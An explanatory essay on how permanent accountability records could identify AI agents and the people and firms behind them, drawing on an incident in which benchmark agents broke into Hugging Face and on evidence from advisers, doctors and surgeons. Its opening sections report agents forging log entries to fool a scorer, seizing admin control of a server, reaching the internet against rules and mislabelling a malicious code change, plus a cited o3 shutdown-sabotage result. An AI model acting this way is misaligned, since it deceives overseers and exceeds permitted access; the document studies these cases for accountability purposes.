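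At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained entries that misrepresented what the agent had run or the output it received. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases the investigators knew about and a more skilful forgery might be undetectable. The investigators saw no agent succeed in deleting earlier entries.

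OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on the same day, states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems inconsistent with the 96 transcripts, which came from OpenAI. The company may mean a different set of logs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so neither document explains the difference.

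There is a smaller doubt about whether the copy of the board is accurate. OpenAI made the copy on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the system that ran the server. The investigators think it unlikely that an agent changed the messages, but they cannot rule it out. If an outsider had held a fingerprint of the board since 13 July, it would have settled the question.

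### When AI agents do the investigating

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed subagents and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators checked samples, but say that in practice they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent.

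Some of the mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The AI-written account did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

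About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly analyzing its own behavior. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. Having another developer's model repeat part of the work would be a sensible check, though OpenAI might be reluctant to show a competitor's model its transcripts. The investigators reply that a similar inquiry without AI would have been impossible in the time they had. That seems right, but the figure of 700 attackers and everything about their motives depend on an AI model's reading of the transcripts. Those findings are much less firm than the message count, which anyone with the copy of the board can check.

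### OpenAI's terms

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for six days in total. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators were free to outline the scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove anything else that was not already public. It let them publish 30 of the more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the private version, and they had to paraphrase any others they used. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

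The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Disabling a model that had just taken part in a break-in was sensible, but it prevented the most direct test of why the agents had joined.

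On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators and criticised OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms" and for taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants neutral investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the NTSB has. They would consider requiring this by law after serious incidents.

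Wijk and colleagues defend the exercise as an excellent precedent. OpenAI's staff answered their questions, nine researchers spoke to them at some length, and the company supplied more data after complaints that some was missing. METR took no payment apart from the free computing. The investigators disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

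That honest disclosure is also the best argument for the commenter's side, because an investigator with legal powers, such as the proposed federal body, would not have to consider whether the next company will grant access.

The right to redact probably did less damage in the OpenAI investigation than it can do elsewhere. Readers lost much more through the questions that the investigators could not ask. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR was allowed to say so.

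### What OpenAI's staff knew

The seven questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. They did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards were adequate, or how well OpenAI's staff had responded. The fullest account of those subjects comes from OpenAI itself.

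OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. On 12 May an agent left a note on the shared server asking others for a missing file. By about 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed both this forbidden access and the use of the server as a message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders connected it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

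The server failed late on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity. The next day, responders found agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, revoked the login many agents had shared, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again within about a day. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

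According to OpenAI, when it restored the server, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. But its responders had known about the board since 27 June. The report does not explain where the information got lost between them, or identify, even by role, who approved the restart. Under Thompson's test, the leaders' ignorance excuses them only if they had no good reason to expect more trouble of this kind. Agents had just taken over a server, which seems like a good reason to expect it. Judging the leaders fairly would still require knowing what the responders told them, which the outside investigators had no mandate to find out.

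OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and it is still reviewing how its staff handle such incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI explains the agents' behaviour in more detail. Cheating and probing of the surrounding systems increased during training runs that contributed to the research model, and training sometimes rewarded them. OpenAI had also taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes that this carried over to improvised channels. If so, people who designed the training contributed to the attack weeks before it began. Impossible exercises also played a part. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that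 agents discussed on the board.

The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes agents trying to steal solutions. In the hour that Wijk and colleagues examined, about 60 percent of the new attackers were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30 percent to get solutions or other agents' records. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop an agent that is looking for the scorer. However, the 60 percent figure comes from an AI classifier, and the investigators found that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

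Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) puts the outside report at 91 pages and OpenAI's at 37. The outside report is a better guide to what the agents did. But a reader who wants to know which people should answer for the attack has to rely on the report from OpenAI, which California is now suing over the incident.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

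Anthropic has asked METR to investigate four incidents in which Claude models attacked real outside systems during hacking exercises. A single instance worked alone in each run, so nobody disputes which one acted, but it is still unclear why.

In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures. A misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet, and in its written reasoning, Claude kept describing what it found there as a simulation. Anthropic later changed its mind after restarting the models from points within the transcripts and altering the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

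An internal research model broke off its attack when it identified the systems as real, but in most reruns it carried on. Judging the model by its one recorded run would therefore have overstated how reliably it would stop. The investigators at OpenAI could not rerun the main model, so they could not check whether the few agents that held back there would usually do so.

METR's terms at Anthropic look better, at least as written. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents using AI. While gathering transcripts for METR, before the inquiry had properly begun, Anthropic found a group that this search had missed, which included the fourth incident. It then scanned about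 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

By early December 2026 METR did not appear to have published its findings, so Anthropic's diagnosis still rests on its own tests.

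## How could a permanent record identify an AI agent that can be copied, updated or deleted?

An accountability record links conduct to an identified person, firm or AI agent, and is kept after the team has dispersed. The link is easy to maintain for the contract engineer, who will be the same person at the next client, but much harder to maintain for an AI agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose their own names, and one accidentally posted under another's. Before a firm can keep a record on an AI agent, it has to decide what the record is about, and in the refund case there are at least five candidates.

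| Subject of the record | In the refund case | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model that the contracting firm's two subagents ran on | Many other firms use it under different instructions |
| Version | The exact release of that model | The developer will eventually replace it |
| Instance | The subagent that wrote the wrong rule | It no longer exists |
| Deployment | The contracting firm's set-up: a model, standing instructions and tools | The firm can change any part and keep the name |
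| Owner | The contracting firm | A firm's name does not show which of its AI agents made the mistake |

The right choice depends on the cause of the error. If the model tends to misread insurance terms, the record should be about the version, because other customers have the same problem. If the contracting firm wrote bad standing instructions, the record should be about the deployment. Nobody may know the cause on day 90, so a careful firm would store all five and leave the question open.

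### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues, who propose penalising AI agents, distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI agent to a human principal, ideally the person most able to control it, much as banks check who is behind an account. Thick identity identifies a lasting AI actor with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the actor that did wrong.

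Arbel and colleagues explain the second idea with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as a single actor and punish both. Whether the twins should count as one actor or two depends on what they want, and the same would be true of an AI agent and its copies.

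Nobody has a reliable way to tell where one AI agent ends and another begins. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the instructions added that the computer held "the only copy of you". Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern to copies of themselves. This evidence is weak because the added sentence also made the shutdown sound more serious.

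If every edit in the refund case had carried a thin identity, naming the firm that ran the subagent, the insurer would have known on day 90 whose subagent wrote the wrong rule, even though the contracting firm had erased its logs. The insurer still wouldn't have known whether the rule came from the orchestrator's message or whether anyone had been careless.

Under thick identity, all six subagents might count as a single actor because they worked towards one goal under one orchestrator, even though two firms ran them on two models. That would not help divide the $120,000 between the firms.

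### A number for every instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the firm running an AI system give each instance an ID. The ID would have one part for the system and one for the instance. It would come with the system's published documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that started this one or that this one started. A long-lived instance could also have its own incident history.

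The instance would send its ID with each request to an outside service, such as a bank, and auditors and regulators could obtain the ID later. Some details could be restricted, so a shop might see the ID while only the authorities could see the user's name. Chan and colleagues leave open how long an ID should remain readable after the instance stops, but one that expired after 30 days would have been useless to the insurer.

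Their rules for change are more definite:

- If a user reloads a saved instance, it should probably keep its ID.
- If a user splits a conversation into two branches, each branch gets a new ID with a link to the original.
- If someone retrains the model on extra data or replaces it, the system part of the ID changes.

Under the last rule, the orchestrator's ID would have shown the update, so anyone who questioned it on day 90 would have known that a different model was answering.

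An incident history is of little use for a subagent that existed for less than an hour, because nobody will deal with it again. The links between IDs are more useful. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose AI agent starts several others, through different companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company stores the ID of each agent that calls, and the police follow the links back to the user. They concede that the police could probably have traced the calls through internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an internet address may not reliably identify an instance of an agent.

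Someone might alter an AI agent's ID in transit, forge one, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong instance. Existing cryptography can address all three problems, but it cannot ensure that the information attached to an ID is true. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. A user can also copy a conversation into a new instance by hand, which leaves the new instance unlinked to the old one, and people who run models on their own computers have no outside firm to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where AI agents make large payments or contact people. They also warn against using an ID as the only evidence in an investigation, because a forged one could lead to a false accusation.

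### NIST and AI agents inside a firm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with the narrower problem of how an organisation should identify the AI agents in its own systems. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public whether an AI agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to bind it to a human's identity. They did not answer these questions but listed existing standards that might help, including SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM, which lets an organisation create, update and revoke identities across many systems.

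With these tools, the insurer would issue the identities, hold the records and decide who could read them. Customers would normally have to go to court to see any records. When a subagent finished, the insurer could revoke its identity everywhere, so that any forgotten keys would stop working. The insurer should keep the old identifier and never reuse it, because otherwise a deleted subagent's history could be attributed to a new one.

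NIST's paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Kotz reports that two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that distinguish what a human intended from what the AI agent did. In a post that draws on the responses, NIST says identity systems have had many of the problems for decades. NIST now plans to build a demonstration. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and now calls AI agents "SI agents", for "super intelligence".

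The first version of NIST's project will not cover outside AI agents from untrusted sources. That limit is sensible at first, since an organisation controls its own systems. But the insurer's hardest problem was with two subagents that another firm ran, and NIST's work may help least with that problem.

### A register that no firm controls

Firms that do not trust one another could use a public register of AI agents. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes one for Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and no single owner can rewrite. The register has three parts, which record an agent's identity, what its clients say about it, and whether independent validators have checked its work (Singh, 2026).

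The owner registers the AI agent and receives a digital token that represents the agent's identity. Reviews of the agent are public, and Monad, which runs a different blockchain, says they cannot be changed. Monad also says the identity can be transferred, so an owner could sell an AI agent's name together with its good reviews.

A permanent entry is therefore only as reliable as its link to the AI agent. An AI developer objected in the proposal's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, that the AI agent's signature does not include the underlying model. An owner could earn good reviews with a strong model, switch to a cheap one and keep the reviews. After bad reviews, the owner could register again. The insurer's updated orchestrator would likewise have kept a reputation its predecessor earned.

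The reviews also need checking. Antoine (2026), in *ERC-8004*, imagines an AI agent with 340 reviews and a 97 percent success rate that is about to win a $15,000 job, and asks who entered those numbers. The register stores raw feedback and leaves the scoring to others, so two services can give the same AI agent different scores. Reviews can also come too early. If the insurer had reviewed the contracting firm's coding service when the job ended, the review would probably have been good, because the insurer did not discover the overcharging for another 90 days.

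There is little evidence that permanent records are being used to identify AI agents. RNWY's *ERC-8004* reports more than 24,000 registrations in the first week on Ethereum's main network. RNWY sells identity services for AI agents, so it benefits from making the market look large. The figure also doesn't show how many of the registered agents did any work, or how many had the same owner.

### A corporation run by AI

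The most ambitious proposal is to create a legal boundary for an AI agent instead of looking for a natural one. Arbel and colleagues would let humans set up an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Like an ordinary company, it would remain the same legal person even if its owners replaced every member.

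When humans found an A-corp, they give its master key, a secret cryptographic code, to one or more AI managers. A manager uses the key to sign the company's acts, and can issue limited certificates to other AI agents and later withdraw them. In one example, one agent may inspect network settings but not change them, while another may approve purchases of up to $100. Anything an AI agent does under a valid certificate counts as the A-corp's act. The company cannot argue that an agent exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the agent as a separate actor. If an act has no certificate, the A-corp has not legally acted.

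A national registry would store each A-corp's owners and the public keys that match its secret ones. A bank could check a signature in milliseconds, much as a browser checks a website. The registry could also list limits on an AI agent's authority, such as a maximum of $10,000 or an end date, and any transaction outside those limits would fail. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that humans govern through software, so Arbel and colleagues consider the legal step modest. Those organisations usually rely on a blockchain, but an A-corp wouldn't need one, because its purpose is to make owners known to the state.

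Arbel and colleagues are less clear about who could look up the owners. They want founders to disclose ownership and record any change publicly. But they also compare the certificate to a credit card, where the shop sees only that the card is valid and the bank reveals the customer's name if the law requires it. Public disclosure would be much better for an injured stranger.

In the refund case, the orchestrator and the insurer's four subagents could have belonged to one A-corp, and the contracting firm's two subagents to another. On day 90 both A-corps would still have existed. Their signed certificates would have shown whose subagent wrote the rule and who had delegated the work, whether or not the updated orchestrator was "the same" AI agent. But the insurer and the contracting firm were already companies and both still existed, so most of the benefit would have come from the signatures,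 which the two firms could have agreed to use without any new kind of company.

### Would scarce resources make an A-corp coherent?

A registered owner supplies thin identity directly. The argument for thick identity takes more steps:

1. Whatever an AI agent is trying to do, it needs resources, above all computing power, without which it cannot run.
2. AI agents would hold those resources through an A-corp, and a court could take them away.
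3. An AI manager would therefore give broad powers only to AI agents that it believed shared its goals.
4. Managers that misjudged this would lose the company's money, and their A-corps would run out of computing power.
5. The surviving A-corps would act as if they had coherent goals, and would respond to fines as ordinary companies do.

Suppose one instance of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book a flight to Copenhagen. If the first holds the master key, it might let the second compare taxi prices but not let it buy plane tickets. Outsiders don't need to know either instance's goals. Arbel and colleagues call A-corps "markets for personal identity".

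The argument is appealing because it doesn't require reading an AI agent's goals, and because ordinary companies develop controls in roughly this way. But step 3 assumes that the manager cares about the company's future. An AI agent whose only goal is to finish today's job has little reason to protect money that a court might take next year. Arbel and colleagues link to an online simulation of how models respond to legal incentives, but their article reports no results from it. In the Hugging Face attack, many AI agents shared a single login. This suggests that AI agents are not careful with keys by default, but it doesn't refute the argument, because those agents had no property to lose.

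Step 4 has a different weakness, because competition rewards companies that make money, even by overcharging. An A-corp that kept the refund program's overcharges would have been $120,000 richer for up to 90 days, and many customers would never notice that $40 was missing. Competition would favour lawful A-corps only if victims found the harm often enough and made the company pay for it. Competition also works by letting badly run companies fail, after they have already harmed people.

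Arbel and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that they treat software as if it had wants and fears. They answer that they are describing only its behaviour. This answers the philosophical objection, but experiments are still needed to show whether AI agents will reliably respond to penalties.

Another worry is that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to rebel, and that an A-corp would give it money in the meantime. One reply is that the law can see and confiscate wealth in a registered company, that a lawful way to gain resources makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would defend an order they profit from. This is reasonable as long as the wealth stays in the company, but an AI planning to rebel would have good reason to move it out first.

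The broadest objection is that AI-run companies ("A-corps") could come to own much of the economy and leave humans with little power. Arbel and colleagues reply that, without A-corps, they expect the gains from automation to go to a few AI developers. They add that A-corps could be taxed and that humans would keep the vote. But people who raise this objection often doubt that political power would survive such a large shift in wealth, and the reply mostly assumes that it would.

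The article also promises to deal with criminals who switch identities and with single catastrophic harms, but its replies cover neither.

### Stolen keys, empty companies and missing certificates

If one of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had found an A-corp's master key instead of login details, it could have signed contracts in the company's name. The A-corp rule, read literally, would hold the company to those contracts, although ordinary agency law usually would not. The rule gives companies a strong reason to guard their keys, but it conflicts with Chan and colleagues' advice not to treat an ID as conclusive. A fairer rule would protect outsiders who had no reason for suspicion and let the company disown anything signed after it reported the theft. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. Better protection would make theft rarer,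 but the law would still have to decide who pays for the losses when it happens.

An A-corp might also have very little money. Suppose the contracting firm had put its two subagents in an A-corp with $5,000. If a court held that A-corp liable for half of the $120,000, the insurer would collect $5,000 of the $60,000 it was owed. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, partly to encourage people to register, so the owner would lose only the $5,000. They rely on courts to "pierce the veil", or make owners pay, when owners have underfunded or misused a company.

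Courts do not always hold owners personally liable for harm their companies cause. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite, a pedestrian hit by a taxi sued a man who had divided his taxis among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable just because the companies had so little. Arbel and colleagues doubt that firms would create an A-corp for every instance, because registration and funding cost money and AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But the taxi case shows that a firm can gain a lot from creating far fewer companies than that.

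Requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance before registration would be more dependable than a lawsuit afterwards. It would also help when harm takes time to appear, since an owner could withdraw the profits and close the company within 90 days. Creditors can sometimes recover such payments, but they first have to discover that someone owes them money. Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability instead of limited liability if experience showed a need for it.

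The most serious gap is acts done without a certificate. An AI agent needs a certificate to sign a contract or use a bank account, but not to break into a computer. If an uncertified act does not count as the company's, an AI agent that expected trouble could leave the certificate off.

Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration will not be enough, because some AI agents will lie and some businesses would prefer not to ask. They want the law to require registration for AI agents that take economically significant actions, and to make businesses check for it. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. Unregistered AI agents would then struggle to buy anything, including computing power. A lighter version would apply only to high-risk areas such as finance and healthcare.

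Such a rule would work best against an AI agent that needs something from a law-abiding business. OpenAI's agents didn't need anything from one, because they already had computing power and reached the internet through a shared server. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer is in much the same position. In those cases the victim would still have to find out who was running the software, so under an A-corp law, leaving off a certificate should never protect the person or firm behind an AI agent.

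## Would permanent records make people and firms behave better?

Suppose the insurer could identify everyone who contributed to the refund error and name them in a permanent record that future clients could read. The contract engineer might review the next program more carefully, but might also turn down difficult reviews or persuade the next client to keep a mistake quiet. Financial advisers, doctors and surgeons in the United States have been subject to such records for decades, with mixed results.

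### Financial advisers who find new jobs

Anyone can look up an American financial adviser's disciplinary history on BrokerCheck, a free website. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used its data to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted only 6 of the site's 23 kinds of entry as misconduct, including regulatory penalties and complaints resolved in the customer's favour. About 7 percent of advisers had at least one such entry, and between a quarter and a third of those had more than one. If misconduct were random, only about 2 percent of them would have had a second.

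Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even when Egan and colleagues compared people at the same firm, in the same county and year. Firms often reacted strongly to misconduct, and 48 percent of advisers left their firm in the year after an entry, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But 44 percent of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52 percent of leavers with no recent misconduct. Their new employers tended to pay less and to have more advisers with records.

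The record predicts misconduct well, but many customers and some firms don't act on it. Egan and colleagues suggest that some customers don't know it exists or can't interpret it. Their study cannot show whether advisers would behave worse without the website, because it has no comparison group without public records. A public record of the contracting firm's mistakes would likewise help a careful insurer, but a less careful one might hire the firm anyway.

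### A data bank that hospitals avoided

Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) in 1986 to stop incompetent doctors from moving to hospitals that knew nothing of their past. Hospitals must check it when a doctor applies to practise there and every two years afterwards, according to NPDB's *Hospitals*. The agency that runs it estimated from a survey that new information from the data bank affected 48,075 decisions about licences, appointments and memberships in one year. That suggests employers use the records, though it doesn't show that patients became safer.

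The weak point of permanent records is reporting. A hospital must file a report when it restricts a doctor's right to practise there for more than 30 days because of competence or conduct. *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight*, by Levine and Wolfe, found that 49 percent of hospitals had never filed one by the end of 2007. The government had expected 5,000 reports a year and received about 650. The forecast may have been too high, and some small hospitals may have had nothing to report. But Levine and Wolfe describe hospitals that kept suspensions to 30 days or less or had doctors take a "leave of absence". The legal penalty for failing to report is that a hospital's reviewers temporarily lose their protection from lawsuits, and after 18 years no hospital had received it.

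The Becker's Hospital Review article *3 loopholes incentivize hospitals to not report physician safety concerns* adds that hospitals warn doctors to resign before an investigation opens. *Hospitals Underreport to NPDB, Creating Doubt* describes a health system that admitted it let two surgeons resign while on leave and reported neither.

Insurers must also report malpractice payments, but only those made on behalf of a named individual. Lawyers can therefore keep a payment out of a doctor's file by removing the doctor's name from the settlement. *Cross-Sectional Analysis of the 1039 U.S. Physicians* cites an estimate that this loophole causes paid claims to be undercounted by about 20 percent. In *Impact of the National Practitioner Data Bank on Resolution of Malpractice Claims*, Waters, Studdert and colleagues found that doctors and their insurers became less likely to settle after the data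 bank opened, especially for payments under $50,000. Some injured patients may have had to fight harder for compensation because their doctors wanted to keep payments off their records.

The insurer and the contracting firm could make a similar bargain by agreeing to describe the $120,000 as a discount on future work. A record that relies on firms to report their own errors needs an outside check. For example, an auditor could compare the errors a firm reports with the complaints it receives from customers and the repayments it makes to them.

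### Surgeons and sicker patients

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for patients' health, but surgeons could learn more by examining a patient than the states could from their data, so they could improve their scores by turning away patients who were sicker than the data showed.

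Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. They studied bypass patients, whom surgeons can usually choose, and all patients admitted with a heart attack, whom hospitals mostly have to take. After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their average hospital use in the year before surgery, a measure of how ill they were, fell by 3.7 to 5.3 percent. Heart attack patients showed no such fall, so the change probably came from surgeons choosing healthier patients.

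Sicker patients did worse as a result. Among heart attack patients who had already been in hospital the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. Publication also led more of the sickest patients to go to teaching hospitals, which probably gave them better care. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that publication did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

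Earlier studies of New York had reached the opposite conclusion because fewer patients were dying after bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues found the same improvement when they counted only people who had the operation, but attributed it to the healthier mix of patients. Their data cover at most the first four years, so they could have missed later improvements in care. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), which draws on a later study by Chen and Meinecke, concludes that quality improves, but that both the improvement and the patient selection appear only when results are public. If that is right, keeping scores private would prevent some gaming but also some improvement.

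A firm that ranked its approvers by failed releases would create the same temptation. An engineer could score very well by approving changes to a web page's colour and leaving refund programs to someone less cautious. Refusing work is sometimes right, as it would have been with the refund program. The record should therefore include how difficult each job was, how much time the approver had, and which jobs the approver declined and why.

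### When a new name costs nothing

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a game in which players are paired at random in each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. But if players can change their names for free, a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer.

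Players could stop trusting everyone after a single offence, but then one accident would end cooperation for the whole group. It works better to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes exploit newcomers, who put up with it to earn a good name. Anyone who drops a bad name has to pay again. In a large group where mistakes are rare, the average payoff per round is then

1 − α/(2 − α),

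where α is the share of players who leave and are replaced each round. Permanent names would give an average of almost 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the group loses about 5 percent of the possible gains, and if a quarter leave, it loses about 14 percent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement with free names does significantly better. Honest newcomers bear much of the cost, and it grows with turnover, which is bad news for teams that change constantly.

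An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may also keep out honest newcomers who can't afford it.

Replacing an AI agent's name costs almost nothing. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the ERC-8004 register on three blockchains and found more than 170,000 registered AI agents by mid-May 2026. Only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and a working service. The researchers flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers as coordinated fake identities, and calculated that building or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. Some of the flagged reviewers may have been genuine, but reviews this cheap are worth very little as evidence. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) also describes making identities and reviews costly enough to be informative as an open problem.

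A good reputation can even increase the temptation to cheat, as Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) show with a mathematical model in *Tempting the Agent*. Suppose an AI service with an excellent record handles $100,000 of customers' money in a month. It can earn a $5,000 fee honestly, or steal $30,000 and spend $100 on a new identity. Ignoring running costs, stealing brings in $24,900 more that month, so the service has a reason to stay honest only if its reputation is worth at least that much in future business. Forfeiting a $24,900 deposit after a theft would cancel that gain, but Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits also tie up honest services' money.

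None of this could have deterred the refund subagent, which had no future business to lose.

### Should the record follow the owner?

The contracting firm wants future business, and it chose the subagents' model, instructions and checks. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes systems in which AI agents inherit a collective reputation from their creators, which makes it harder to escape a bad record by making copies. It also asks whether an operator under sanctions should be able to create new agents. A firm gains much less by starting again if its old record follows it into every new deployment. An honest firm also benefits, because customers need not be suspicious of each new subagent it starts.

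The model's developer needs a separate record, but a simple count of failures would be unfair, because a developer with a million customers will have more failures than one with ten. The doctors' data bank has this flaw. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* notes that the data bank doesn't record how many operations took place, and that reports arrive a median of three years after the event. By then, the developer may well have retired the model. The developer's record should show errors per job for similar jobs, and each error should appear in it within weeks.

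Owners can also change their business's name by closing one company and opening another. Friedman and Resnick's remedy for individuals is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who someone is and issues one lasting pseudonym for each community, using encryption so that even the intermediary cannot tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. For firms, the identifier could belong to the people who control the company, so they would have to use it again for their next one. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was about 40 percent more common at advisory firms where an owner or executive had a record of it. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that customers can learn more from the owners' names than from a new company name.

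### Protecting the engineers

A hospital checks a doctor's file every two years, but a contract engineer who works for ten clients a year could face ten checks in that year. One unfair entry could lose the engineer a lot of work. In *Doe v Rodgers Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023), a doctor complains that a hospital reported him for giving up his privileges during an investigation that it had concealed from him. The petition quotes the government's position that it cannot review whether a hospital gave a doctor adequate due process. The petition gives only the doctor's side of the dispute, but a right to challenge an entry does little good if nobody can examine how the employer reached it.

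The insurer should therefore show the engineer the evidence before making an entry, hold a hearing and attach the engineer's reply. American law encourages some of this in hospitals by protecting reviewers from damages only if they give the doctor adequate notice and a hearing. Someone independent of the insurer should decide disputes about an entry's accuracy.

How long to keep an entry depends on what it records. In the first year after a misconduct entry, 11 percent of financial advisers received another. The figure was about 4 percent in the fifth year and 1.5 percent in the ninth, still more than double the usual 0.6 percent. These rates support keeping serious misconduct on file for several years. An honest mistake is much less informative. Egan and colleagues note that malpractice affects more than half of American doctors at some point, so a single claim is weak evidence that a doctor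 is unusually careless.

Existing law provides some of these protections. European workers can ask to see the personal data held about them and have errors corrected. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires employers to give applicants a copy of any report compiled by an outside company before rejecting them because of it. Most unfavourable entries drop out of these reports after seven years, but that limit doesn't apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more, which would include many engineering jobs. Courts have disagreed about whether the Act protects independent contractors.

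Limiting access to a record reduces the damage an entry can do. The doctors' data bank is closed to the public, and doctors can read their own files, but hospitals still avoided reporting, so confidentiality does not remove the incentive to conceal. Keeping learning files separate from lasting records should help more, since people report more incidents when they don't expect punishment, as Danish air traffic controllers did. The insurer could put its account of the refund error in a learning file that identifies people by role and stays closed to future clients. Only a finding of recklessness, after a hearing, would go into the engineer's lasting record. The insurer could still call recklessness an honest mistake to protect a valued employee, so an outsider should check a sample of the learning files.

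### What carries over to AI agents

The evidence about gaming applies best to mixed teams, because people and firms decide what to report and which jobs to accept. A contracting firm could protect its AI service's score by sending difficult jobs to an unrated service, much as surgeons avoided sicker patients. Unlike a surgeon, the firm could also drop the service's name after a bad month.

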